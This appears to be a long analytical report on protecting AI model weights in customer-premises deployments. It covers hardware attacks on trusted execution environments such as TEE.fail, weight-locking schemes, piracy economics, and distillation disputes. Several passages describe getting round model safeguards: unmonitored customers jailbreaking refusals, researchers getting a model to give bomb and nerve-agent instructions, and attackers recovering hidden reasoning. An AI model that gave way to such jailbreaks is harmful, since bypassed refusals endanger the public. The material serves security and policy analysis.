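Confidential computing does not stop a lawful customer from misusing the model. The developer cannot see the questions a customer asks on a disconnected server. The customer is paying for that privacy, but it means the developer cannot watch for dangerous requests and ban accounts, as Anthropic does with Claude.

The lock preserves the refusals the developer trained into the model, because the customer can't change the weights. But people also get around refusals with cleverly worded questions, and a customer with a private server could try thousands of them unobserved. The developer could put a second program in the protected memory to check each question and block dangerous ones. That would keep the data on the customer's server, but the developer would not learn about failed attempts or be able to respond quickly when somebody found a way past the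 program.

Protecting the weights may therefore not be enough to justify installing the most dangerous models on a customer's premises. In a later paper on security in its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI said that some advanced models may pose risks that make them unsuitable for certain deployment environments. A bank that wants help with paperwork can probably use a less capable model, but a government laboratory studying biological threats may need the dangerous abilities. The model's developer then has to trust the laboratory's users as well as the server.

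## Tests of technical locks: attacks on secure hardware, and models that need a key

Google's Gemini server protects the model's weights only as long as its processors' keys stay secret. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that extracts such keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. Other researchers have tried putting the lock in the weights file or in the chip that runs the model. Those designs also rely on the assumption that an attacker cannot reach the key.

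### An attack on confidential computing for under $1,000

Confidential computing relies on protected areas of a processor called trusted execution environments (TEEs). The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so someone who taps the connection should see only unreadable data. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a memory module and the processor and recorded the encrypted traffic.

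The attacks exploited repetition in the encrypted data rather than breaking the encryption itself. Intel's and AMD's server processors turn the same data at the same memory location into the same encrypted output every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually build a dictionary of what they stand for. Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The simpler method used in server processors raised the limit to a terabyte. Large language models need far more than 512 megabytes, so the protection became practical for them only with the weaker method.

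The attack affected protection from all three of the main chip makers:

| Maker | Protection | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine | Extracted the key behind a machine's attestation and forged reports with it |
| AMD | SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine | Extracted a signing key from software running inside the protected machine |
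| Nvidia | Confidential computing on GPUs | Passed Nvidia's check while running programs with no protection |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and his colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, including an outdated measuring instrument, and think a hobbyist could do the same.

The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system. A news report quoted by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says it takes 15 minutes. Either is short enough for a technician with an excuse to be near the machine to carry out the attack.

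### What one stolen key can do

The Intel key is the most valuable of these secrets because people rely on its signatures to decide whether to trust a machine. Someone who has the key can produce a false attestation report with a genuine signature, for any software on any computer. The machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had all of Intel's latest updates, so a customer checking the signature would have had no reason to be suspicious.

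The Nvidia result followed from this. The researchers took a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged report from the processor, so they did not have to break into a GPU. They used this method against two applications, including an interface for a language model.

They did not steal a closed model, but a thief with a forged report could get the decryption key from the developer's key server and use it in a program that saves the weights to a disk. The GPU's memory protection would not matter, because the weights would never have to enter a protected GPU.

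A successful attack does more damage when many computers share a key. Secret, a blockchain network that promises private transactions, stored the same master key in the protected memory of every computer that checked its transactions. The researchers obtained that key by attacking one of these computers. An AI developer could encrypt the weights with a different key for each customer, so that a key stolen from one customer would not open another's file. This would help less than it does with private data, because every file contains the same model.

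### Whether physical attacks count

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and says that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of what its products are meant to stop. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations.

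Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Cloud customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the company that owns the machine, and that company always has physical access.

The makers have a reasonable defence, because their technical documents had long said that server protection relies on the data centre's operator for physical security, and most attackers are nowhere near the machine. Confidential computing still protects against an intruder who breaks in over the network, or an administrator who has a password but can't enter the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a stranger cannot walk into a Google data centre and attach devices to the memory, and considers it reasonable to depend on this in most cases. But it warns that the guarantee then depends entirely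 on the data centre keeping people, including its own staff, away from the hardware.

A complete repair probably requires new chips. Intel told the researchers that updating the built-in software of existing processors could not change how they encrypt memory. In their 2026 summary, Chuang and colleagues expected such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some services have instead started to check where a machine is. Ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the software but not their location, so an operator could move a certified workload to an uncontrolled place without the user noticing. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a known data centre. A stricter option is to release keys only to individual processors listed as being in secure places. According to Chuang and his colleagues, several blockchain services were introducing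 both checks.

### When the customer has the machine

Location checks do little to protect on-site deployments, because the approved location is the customer's own building. The customer has physical access to the server all day and can practise the attack on another one first. Google's connected Gemini server relies on Intel attestation, so it is probably vulnerable too, although the researchers did not break into any Google service.

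A list of approved processors would still be worthwhile because it would force a dishonest customer to attack Google's certified machine itself. Without the list, the customer could buy a second server of the same type, extract its key and use that key to request Gemini's weights. If the Gemini appliance's reported tamper detection also covers devices added to the memory, it would address the weakness much more directly than a location check. The attacker would also have to take control of the operating system, and Google manages the software on the connected server.

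Most customers would never attack the server. A bank that pays for Gemini has little to gain from doing so and could lose a great deal in court. The more likely thief is an employee, or a spy who gets a job at the bank. An intruder needs only a short time alone with the machine, so it helps if the bank locks its server room and records who enters. The chip makers assumed this protection would be in place. It doesn't help the developer if the bank itself wants the weights.

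### CryptoTensors, an encrypted file with its own rules

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper lock that needs no special hardware. It adapts Safetensors, a common file format for model weights, to encrypt each tensor (a table of weights) with a separate random key. A master key then encrypts those keys, so a copied file is useless without it.

The file also carries its own licence conditions in a form that a computer can check. The names and sizes of the tensors stay readable, and a digital signature reveals any change to them or to the conditions. When a customer opens the file:

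1. The loading program checks the signature.
2. It checks the conditions that apply on the customer's machine. These might name a particular device or require attestation.
3. It sends the file's header and information about the machine to a key server, which checks a second set of conditions.
4. If the server approves, it sends the master key.
5. The program decrypts each tensor the first time the model needs it and keeps the readable version in memory.

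Zhu and his colleagues tested the format's speed on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Encryption added only 178 kilobytes to the largest model but made loading much slower. With Transformers, a popular program for running models, the largest model took 108 seconds to load instead of 21. With vLLM, a program for serving many users, it took 112 seconds instead of about 8. Across the six models, loading with vLLM took 6 to 20 times as long.

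A server loads the model once and then runs it for a long time, so the loading delay has a limited effect. If the server restarts once a day, an extra 104 seconds is about 0.12 per cent of its time. After loading, the number of tokens per second in vLLM stayed within 3 per cent of normal. Much of the delay came from copying data in memory. In one detailed measurement, decryption took only about 14 per cent of the loading time, so better programming could probably remove most of the rest.

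The researchers tested no attacks. They assumed that the attacker has the whole file but not the keys, and that the key server is trustworthy. These assumptions fit a burglar who copies a disk or an outsider who finds a download link, but not a customer who has received the master key and wants to keep a readable copy.

That customer could easily alter the loading program to save the readable weights, because the program runs on the customer's own computer and the weights are in its memory after step 5. Pirates in the 1980s similarly altered programs that checked for an original disk. The key server could refuse to send the key unless attestation shows that the loading program is unaltered and running in protected memory. But then confidential computing provides the security, with all its drawbacks and weaknesses, and CryptoTensors is just a convenient way to package the file.

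The format would still have helped in some of the earlier cases. The LLaMA torrent would have spread only encrypted files, at least until an approved researcher also shared the key. Intruders who reached a hosting company's storage, but not its running machines or key server, would have got nothing usable.

### LLA, a model that needs a particular chip

A different approach is to change the weights so that the model gives bad answers unless a chip corrects for the change. DeepLock, a design from 2020, scrambled a model's parameters with a secret key. Another early design flipped the signs of certain values inside the model and trained the model to work only when the hardware flipped them back. Both were meant for models that sort things into categories, such as image classifiers. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models.

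A language model repeatedly multiplies a row of values, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. In simplified form, the owner picks a secret shuffle, *K*, and distributes the weights with their rows in the wrong order. This altered table is *K*ᵀ*W*, where *K*ᵀ is the shuffle that undoes *K*. An authorised chip shuffles the row of values in the same way before multiplying:

(*xK*)(*K*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*

The two shuffles cancel on a chip with the right key, so the model works as before. An ordinary chip, or one with a different key, multiplies the values by the wrong weights.

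Large models tolerate a lot of damage, so shuffling values at random might barely affect them. Li and his colleagues therefore looked for the neurons, the model's small computing units, that most influence its output. But an attacker could then recover most of the model's ability by finding the right place for only a few of these neurons. To prevent this, LLA first mixes the influential values together so that every part of the key matters about equally.

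The shuffle is within groups of 16 neurons, each with 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. Even the smallest version tested, with 256 protected neurons in 16 groups, has about 10²¹³ possible combinations, too many for anyone to try them all.

The researchers tested LLA on four models with about 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. Random wrong keys made all four unusable, but with the older sign-flipping method they usually caused only slight damage. The researchers then let an attacker compare the locked model's answers with those of a working copy and adjust its guess at the key to make them match more closely. The attacks returned at most 86 per cent of the protected neurons to their original places with the smallest key, and at most 38 per cent with the largest, which protected 8,192 neurons. When the researchers replaced LLA's shuffling of neurons with sign-flipping, the same kind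 of attack recovered one model's entire key.

These results are encouraging, but each attack had only two hours on a workstation with one graphics card. Someone trying to unlock a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars could use thousands of chips for months. The extra computation was less than 0.1 per cent for a key of 7,168 bits, but that figure counts only arithmetic operations. A chip maker would have to build the locking circuit into its products, so a developer could not use LLA on GPUs that customers already own.

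Li and his colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the key inside the chip or run an unauthorised model on it. TEE.fail does not disprove this, since LLA's key could stay in tamper-resistant storage and never travel to the memory chips. But it does show that judging such an assumption by the past cost of an attack is risky. An attacker who read the key could also put the rows of *W* back in order to get a model that runs on any chip.

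An attacker without the key could get around the lock by distillation. Li and his colleagues concede that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole protected block, one of the dozens of similar layers in the model. The attacker would already have the other layers and could train the replacement to imitate a working copy. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the part of the block that contains the lock has about 142 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the total. The researchers argue that retraining a model with the wrong key could cost more than training one from scratch, but they report no experiment on replacing the block, so LLA's resistance to a well-funded thief is unknown.

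### The objection that weights have to be readable somewhere

Critics often argue that technical locks must eventually fail because a computer cannot use weights it cannot read. Schneier points out more generally that encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but not in use. A lock can move the readable weights somewhere harder to reach, but it can't eliminate them.

Homomorphic encryption escapes the objection because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. But Zhu and colleagues note that even a model with about 100 million parameters needs several minutes for each pass through its layers when encrypted this way. A language model needs one pass for every token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take hours, and the largest models are thousands of times larger.

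LLA also partly avoids it, because the weights in memory stay in the wrong order while the model runs. But the chip must still hold the correct order, so the secret to protect is now a short key. This is an improvement if the key is easier to hide than a terabyte of weights, though a thief also has much less data to carry out.

The best reply to the objection is that a breakable lock can still be worthwhile if it makes theft expensive, slow or likely to attract attention. The employee who leaked Miqu, for example, would probably not have opened a server, attached a home-made device to its memory and taken over its operating system. Games publishers use Denuvo for the same reason.

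The strength of this reply depends on the attacker. An attack that requires $1,000 and some rare skills is out of reach for most curious employees, but not for a foreign intelligence service, which could also have spent $170,000. The cost of an attack can also fall suddenly, as it did when the price of the equipment dropped by a factor of at least 170. A developer that installs a server for five years is therefore relying on attacks still being expensive enough in the fifth year to deter attackers.

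### Hiding weights in a GPU's memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) assumes that an attacker can read the weights and tries to make them hard to reassemble. Encrypting a GPU's memory would slow the model too much, so Nvidia's confidential computing only controls access to that memory. Someone who used a hardware probe to bypass those controls could copy the weights. Programs that run models also store the weights in long, orderly stretches, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret.

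CloakLM is software that makes a model's weights harder to copy. It loads the layers in a random order, scatters pieces of each tensor across the GPU's memory, and fills the connection between the GPU and the main processor with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying the weights through it. The program running the model has a map of where everything is, so the model's answers do not change.

Jain and his colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. In the two models for which they report this figure, the share of the weights stored in unbroken stretches fell from more than 90 per cent to less than 3 per cent. They then simulated an attack by copying the GPU's memory and trying different orders of the pieces until the reassembled model gave a known correct answer. They could rebuild 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even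 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At those rates, copying a terabyte would take nearly three hours instead of 16 minutes, which gives the defenders longer to notice. The delay for users was small. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte and scattering the pieces took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, but the model then ran at its normal speed as long as the software did not rearrange the memory too often.

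The test shows that CloakLM defeats attacks designed for orderly memory. A cleverer attacker might find clues in the numbers about which pieces belong together. Jain and his colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and expect that determined adversaries may eventually get around the defence.

CloakLM also assumes that the attacker does not control the operating system, because anyone who does can read the map. It could therefore help a developer that runs its own software on rented cloud machines and worries about the hardware or other customers nearby. On a server in the customer's building, it helps only if the customer cannot take over the operating system, and TEE.fail requires the attacker to control the operating system. Scattering the weights in memory also would not stop a thief who forges an attestation report, since the thief would receive the decryption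 key and could read the weights from the file.

### One broken copy

Like copy protection on a game, a lock on model weights only has to be broken once, because a customer who extracts the weights can publish them by torrent. Anyone can then download them without the skill to break the lock. If a developer installs 1,000 servers and one is broken, the other 999 do little to protect the weights. A fingerprint in each copy might identify the broken server, but only after the weights have leaked.

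However, locked servers face different attackers from locked games. Anyone could buy a protected game and attack it at home, at little cost and with little risk of a lawsuit. A developer sells locked servers to a limited number of organisations under contract, so far fewer people can try to break the lock, and those who do have more to lose. This is a strong reason to expect a lock on weights to last longer than one on a game, even if the technology is no better.

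Game pirates publish their cracks, so the publisher soon learns that its protection has failed and can change it for the next release. A rival company or government that stole model weights would probably keep them to itself. Fewer people would then have the model, but the developer would not know to change the lock, and the thief could use the same method on the next model.

A developer that discovers an attack may still have no good remedy. It can stop sending keys to the type of server that failed, which protects future models but also cuts off every honest customer who bought one of those servers. If the fault is in the processor, as with TEE.fail, an update may not fix it. The developer must then replace the hardware, cut off those customers, or keep using protection it knows can be broken.

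## How the economics of weight theft differ from software piracy

Technical protection that somebody will eventually break can still be worth buying if it costs less than the losses it prevents. In the 1990s, economists studied whether protection was worthwhile for software and found that a publisher could sometimes earn more by leaving its programs unprotected. But their reasoning relies on facts about software and its pirates that mostly do not hold for confidential weights.

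### What pirated copies cost a publisher

A pirated copy costs the publisher a sale only if the pirate would otherwise have bought the program. The displacement rate is the share of unlicensed copies that replace a sale in this way, and the margin is what the publisher keeps from each sale after its costs. Pirates may also help the publisher by making its program more popular. The loss is therefore roughly:

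loss = unlicensed copies × displacement rate × margin − gain from a larger user base

Pirates made both points in their own defence. Thornburg (1986), in *A Nation Of Thieves?*, quoted one who asked, "I wasn't going to buy it anyway, so who loses?" Another thought publishers should thank him for the free advertising.

Trade associations preferred larger estimates of the losses from piracy. According to Computerworld's *Software industry's theoretical loss to piracy down last year*, a study for the Business Software Alliance estimated that people pirated 225 million of the 523 million business applications they began using in 1996, and that this cost the industry $11.2 billion. That is about $50 per pirated copy, so if the average price was close to $50, the study in effect counted every pirated copy as a lost sale. If only one in ten had replaced a sale, the loss would have been about $1.1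 billion. BizWest's *Software firms exaggerate costs of piracy worldwide* (1997) similarly criticized the Software Publishers Association's figure of $13.1 billion for 1995, which the media often wrongly reported as publishers' losses.

Music data provide a better measure of how piracy affects legal sales. *Piracy and the Legitimate Demand for Recorded Music* (Hui and Png, 2003) compared CD sales and piracy across countries from 1994 to 1998 and found that piracy reduced demand for legal CDs, but by considerably less than the industry claimed.

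### Why a publisher might tolerate pirates

The last term in the formula can be large when people benefit from using the same program as everyone else. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, argued that a popular program takes its users less time to learn and adapt to their needs. An office worker can ask a colleague how to use a popular spreadsheet, for example, whether or not the colleague paid for it. Pirates therefore make the program more valuable to buyers, who will pay more for it. In Conner and Rumelt's model, leaving a program unprotected can raise the publisher's profit even when piracy is widespread, and can also lower the price.

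According to *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, a publisher may do best without copy protection if protection would make most pirates give up the program rather than buy it.

Suppose a program has 100,000 buyers and 100,000 pirates, and each buyer will pay $100 plus $2 for every 10,000 people who use it. With 200,000 users, the publisher can charge $140 and take in $14 million. If copy protection turns 10 per cent of the pirates into buyers and drives the rest away, there are 110,000 users, all paying $122, and revenue falls to $13.4 million. If it converts 20 per cent, revenue rises to $14.9 million. The publisher breaks even at about 14 per cent, before counting the cost of the protection.

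Competition can make publishers even less willing to use locks. Shy and Thisse (1999), in *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection*, modelled two companies with rival programs. The value of a program to a buyer is

−*x* + μ*n* − *p* + *s*

where *x* measures how far the program is from what the buyer ideally wants, *n* is the number of people using it, μ is how much each user benefits from the others, *p* is the price and *s* is the value of the company's support. A pirate pays nothing and gets no support, so the last two terms disappear. Someone who could do either will therefore buy if the support is worth at least as much as the price.

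When μ is very small, both companies copy-protect their programs. At intermediate values, one company removes its protection and earns more than the other, because its larger user base also attracts paying customers. When μ is large, neither company uses protection. This fits the history of business software fairly well. Software makers dropped copy protection as competition grew, and the database company Ashton-Tate began selling support at the same time.

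### Did pirates really sell spreadsheets?

Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995), in *Software piracy*, tried to measure how much piracy benefits software sellers, using monthly British sales of personal computers, spreadsheets and word processors from January 1987 to August 1992. They estimated that six out of seven users had pirated copies, but these pirates were responsible for more than 80 per cent of new buyers.

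Nobody had counted the pirated copies. Givon and his colleagues inferred them from a model of how products spread by advertising and word of mouth. Let *N* be the number of people with a computer, *X* the number with a legal copy and *Y* the number with a pirated one. In each period:

new buyers = [*a* + α(*b*₁*X* + *b*₂*Y*)/*N*] × (*N* − *X* − *Y*)

new pirates = (1 − α)(*b*₁*X* + *b*₂*Y*)/*N* × (*N* − *X* − *Y*)

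The final bracket is the number of computer owners who do not yet have the program. Advertising persuades a share *a* of them to buy it. Legal users and pirates persuade others, with strengths *b*₁ and *b*₂. Of the people they persuade, a share α buys the program and the rest pirate it. The researchers looked for the values that best reproduced the legal sales.

*Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software* (Waters, 2013) reanalysed the same sales with a method that also shows how uncertain the estimates are. For spreadsheets, the effect was even stronger than Givon and his colleagues had found. Pirates were the only users with a statistically significant influence on others, and in one version of Waters's model, about one in ten of the people they persuaded bought a copy.

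For word processors he reached the opposite conclusion. His model fitted the data better when it allowed unexplained rises in piracy to coincide with unexplained falls in legal sales, and in that version pirates brought in almost no buyers and only took sales away. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a poor basis for a general rule, since it comes from one country, relies on an estimate of piracy that nobody could check, and may be wrong for one of the two products.

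### One theft instead of millions of copies

A software publisher loses little to any single pirate, and its total losses build up over many thousands of copies, which makes them fairly predictable. The developer of a confidential model will probably lose nothing to theft in most years, but one theft could be extremely expensive. The developer's expected loss is the probability of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do.

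Shy and Thisse point out that software piracy can also start from a single diskette, but that diskette does little harm until many people have copies. A company that steals a rival's weights can do serious damage with just one copy, because it can use the model to serve its own customers or speed up its research. It could also run the model privately to produce unlimited training data, including the model's full reasoning, with no risk that the owner will close its account.

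A thief may also be willing to spend far more to steal model weights than to pirate software. Someone who pirates a $50 program saves $50, and will rarely put much more than $50 worth of effort into it unless they break copy protection as a hobby. A company that steals a leading model can avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and save months. Model weights may therefore need protection that would be excessive for a spreadsheet program.

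A government may not care about the model's commercial value. An intelligence agency that steals a model to plan cyberattacks probably would not have bought a subscription otherwise. Its displacement rate is therefore close to zero, and so is the loss calculated with the piracy formula.

If somebody publishes the weights, the formula for software piracy becomes useful again, and the owner's lost sales depend on how many people run the model and how many of them would have paid. Large companies will mostly avoid the stolen model because they are easy to sue, so the remaining users will be those who were least likely to become good customers.

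### What it costs to run a stolen model

People could run pirated spreadsheet software on computers they already had, but the largest AI models need much more hardware. Based on the model sizes given by the investor Tunguz, at one byte per parameter, Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 needs 2.4. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, so running one copy of either model takes three servers. If each server costs $500,000, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the hardware alone costs $1.5 million.

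Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. A thief who wants to serve many customers has to compete with the owner for chips.

A thief who sells access to a stolen model must still pay for computing, which limits how far they can undercut the owner. Suppose a developer spends $40 on computing for every $100 it charges. A thief with equally efficient machines would also spend $40, and so could discount the price by at most 60 per cent. A thief with a few rented servers may not be able to undercut the developer at all. By contrast, someone copying floppy disks could sell a $495 program for the price of a disk.

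The high cost of running a model keeps hobbyists and small competitors from using stolen weights. It does much less to stop a large technology company or a government, which already has chips and would have to pay to run its own model anyway.

### How quickly a model loses value

Stolen weights lose much of their commercial value once anyone can download something as good. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored about 159.

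The lag has been fairly stable. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts it at roughly three to seven months on the same index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It warns that such tests use simple, standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with. The gap in practical use could therefore differ. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) believe that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

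The lag shows how long secrecy has value. Suppose the extra profit from having a better model than anyone can download falls linearly to zero over *T* months. A theft after *t* months then destroys a share (1 − *t*/*T*)² of the original value of secrecy, because fewer months of extra profit remain and each brings in less.

| Time of theft | Value still at risk if open models are 4 months behind | If they are 7 months behind |
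|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| After 1 month | 56 per cent | 73 per cent |
| After 2 months | 25 per cent | 51 per cent |
| After 3 months | 6 per cent | 33 per cent |

On these assumptions, a developer with a four-month lead could remove its technical protection after three months at very little risk, like a games publisher removing Denuvo. The table also suggests that the most valuable weights to steal are those of an unreleased model, since the owner has had no time to profit from them.

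The calculation probably exaggerates how fast the value falls. Customers don't all switch on the day an equally good open model appears, because they also pay for reliability and for having someone else run the model. The lag is also an average over many skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Secrecy about those capabilities may matter for longer, both to the owner and to anyone whose software needs repairing.

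### A stolen copy brings in few customers

The argument for tolerating software pirates assumes that they make the program more attractive to buyers. This effect is much weaker for AI models. In the 1980s, people needed the same spreadsheet program as their colleagues to exchange files, but people who use different AI models can still exchange ordinary documents. A rival or spy will also keep the theft secret, so nobody will hear about the model from them.

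A public leak can still help the company that made the model. The LLaMA leak gave outside developers experience with Meta's models, and the Miqu leak gave Mistral some free publicity. But a company that wants more users can instead let people try its model for free on its own servers, and it can withdraw the offer later. Software companies in the 1980s had no convenient way to do this, because anyone who tried a program needed a copy.

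### Harm to people who were never customers

Software piracy hurts the publisher and perhaps its paying customers. Weight theft could also hurt people with no connection to the owner or the thief, because a thief who runs the model privately can remove its safeguards and use it for crime without anyone noticing.

CBS News reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to bypass its restrictions, after which it gave instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin. The experiment does not show how much the instructions would have helped a real attacker, who would still need materials and skill. A more capable stolen model could be more useful to that attacker, and its owner could not cut off access by closing an account.

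Like the delay from secrecy, the added danger from theft lasts only until an open model has the same abilities. A thief can still misuse the stolen model after that, but could do the same with the open one.

### Distillation, the cheaper way to copy

A rival can distil a model's abilities from its answers instead of stealing its weights. Developers commonly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when a competitor distils theirs without permission.

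In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of such attacks. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a further accusation, against Alibaba, in June. ThePrint and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* published figures from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

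| Accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Announced 23 February | More than 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 |

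The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding their figures together would be wrong. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much the practice has contributed to Chinese AI.

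China rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says that one could also accuse American developers of training on pirated books and other people's web articles. It cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

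Some of the alleged methods were more elaborate than asking a long list of questions. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and then trained on the results, relaying nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This gave Moonshot realistic questions as well as good answers, and its customers paid for part of the work.

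Distillation costs far less than almost any estimate for training a leading model. Assuming each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million. They would have produced about 300 billion tokens, 2 per cent of the 15 trillion that a large model might train on. A rival that distils a model still has to pay for the rest of its own model's training, and the result may be worse than the original.

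Developers can make distillation harder, mainly by hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the intermediate steps a model writes before answering are especially valuable for training because they can contain information the answer leaves out. In OpenAI's internal test, attackers recovered the hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

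These results come from the companies themselves, and a 99 per cent fall in stolen reasoning does not mean that rivals learn 99 per cent less, because customers still have to receive the answers. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been buying records of conversations from legitimate accounts. A developer with customers cannot entirely prevent such sales.

Distillation reduces the value of technical protection for model weights. If a rival can get 60 per cent of the benefit of a theft by distilling the model, technical protection denies that rival only the other 40 per cent. Better defences against distillation give rivals more reason to steal the weights, which makes technical protection more valuable. These defences may also widen the gap between closed and open models, if open developers have relied on distillation to keep up.

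OpenAI also worries that distillation transfers dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. Even harmless answers about programming may teach another model skills useful in cyberattacks.

### When a lock pays for itself

A lock is worth its cost to the owner if

(fall in the probability of a leak) × (loss from a leak) > (customers × cost per customer) + fixed cost

The probability and the costs must cover the same period, such as the model's commercial life. For software, the left-hand side is instead the expected reduction in piracy losses. The figures in the examples below are invented.

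If a publisher sells a program to 1 million people, others make 500,000 unlicensed copies, and 10 per cent of those copies each displace a sale with a $50 margin, the publisher loses $2.5 million. A lock that halves the loss saves $1.25 million, but support calls and inconvenience cost $3 for each honest buyer, or $3 million in total. The publisher should not use the lock, because even one that ended piracy completely would cost more than it saved. A lock that halved piracy would break even only at a displacement rate of 24 per cent.

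Suppose a model developer has 20 on-site customers and, without technical protection, faces a 5 per cent chance of a leak that would cost it $500 million. Protection that reduces the chance to 2 per cent saves an expected $15 million. It costs $5 million to develop plus $200,000 per customer, or $9 million in total, so the developer can expect to be $6 million better off.

If a leak would cost only $100 million, the same lock saves $3 million, which is less than its $9 million price. The lock breaks even when a leak would cost $300 million. Distillation could reduce the added loss from stealing a valuable model to less than that. If rivals could already take 60 per cent of the $500 million by distilling the model, a theft would add only $200 million, and the lock would save $6 million.

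The number of customers matters too, because each one adds to the risk as well as the cost. Suppose that every customer is equally likely to leak the model, at the rates that give 5 and 2 per cent for 20 customers:

| Customers | Chance of a leak without the lock | With the lock | Expected saving on a $500 million loss | Cost of the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 per cent | 0.5 per cent | $3.9 million | $6 million |
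| 20 | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | $15 million | $9 million |
| 100 | 22.6 per cent | 9.6 per cent | $65 million | $25 million |

A developer with five customers does better to choose them carefully and rely on contracts. Technical protection is clearly worthwhile with 100 customers, although a developer might reasonably refuse to serve that many if it still faced a risk of nearly 10 per cent.

The developer can also refuse to install the model in the smaller case. Suppose each of the 20 customers brings in $1 million of profit. Without a lock, the expected loss of $25 million exceeds the $20 million profit, so the developer should not install the model. With the lock, it earns $20 million, expects to lose $10 million to leaks and pays $9 million for protection, which leaves $1 million. The lock is therefore worth $1 million compared with refusing, not the $6 million it saves compared with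 installing the model unprotected. But it also gives 20 customers a model they could not otherwise have had, which copy protection on a CD never did.

The most dangerous mistake in using this test is to treat all leaks as equally costly. Suppose the 5 per cent risk consists of a 4 per cent chance that a careless employee posts an old version, at a cost of $50 million, and a 1 per cent chance that a rival secretly steals the newest one, at a cost of $2.3 billion. The expected loss is still $25 million. A lock that stops most employees but not the rival could cut the total risk from 5 to 2 per cent, as before, but it would reduce the expected loss by only $1.5 million, because the rival accounts for $23 million of it.

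The developer has to guess most of these numbers. It can get quotes for hardware and measure how much a lock slows its customers down, but there have been too few known thefts to estimate the probability of one. It is therefore more useful to calculate how much a lock would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. A lock that costs $9 million and protects against a $500 million loss must reduce it by at least 1.8 percentage points. The developer can then ask its security staff whether they believe the lock would do so against the people likely to attack it.

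### When the developer and the public disagree

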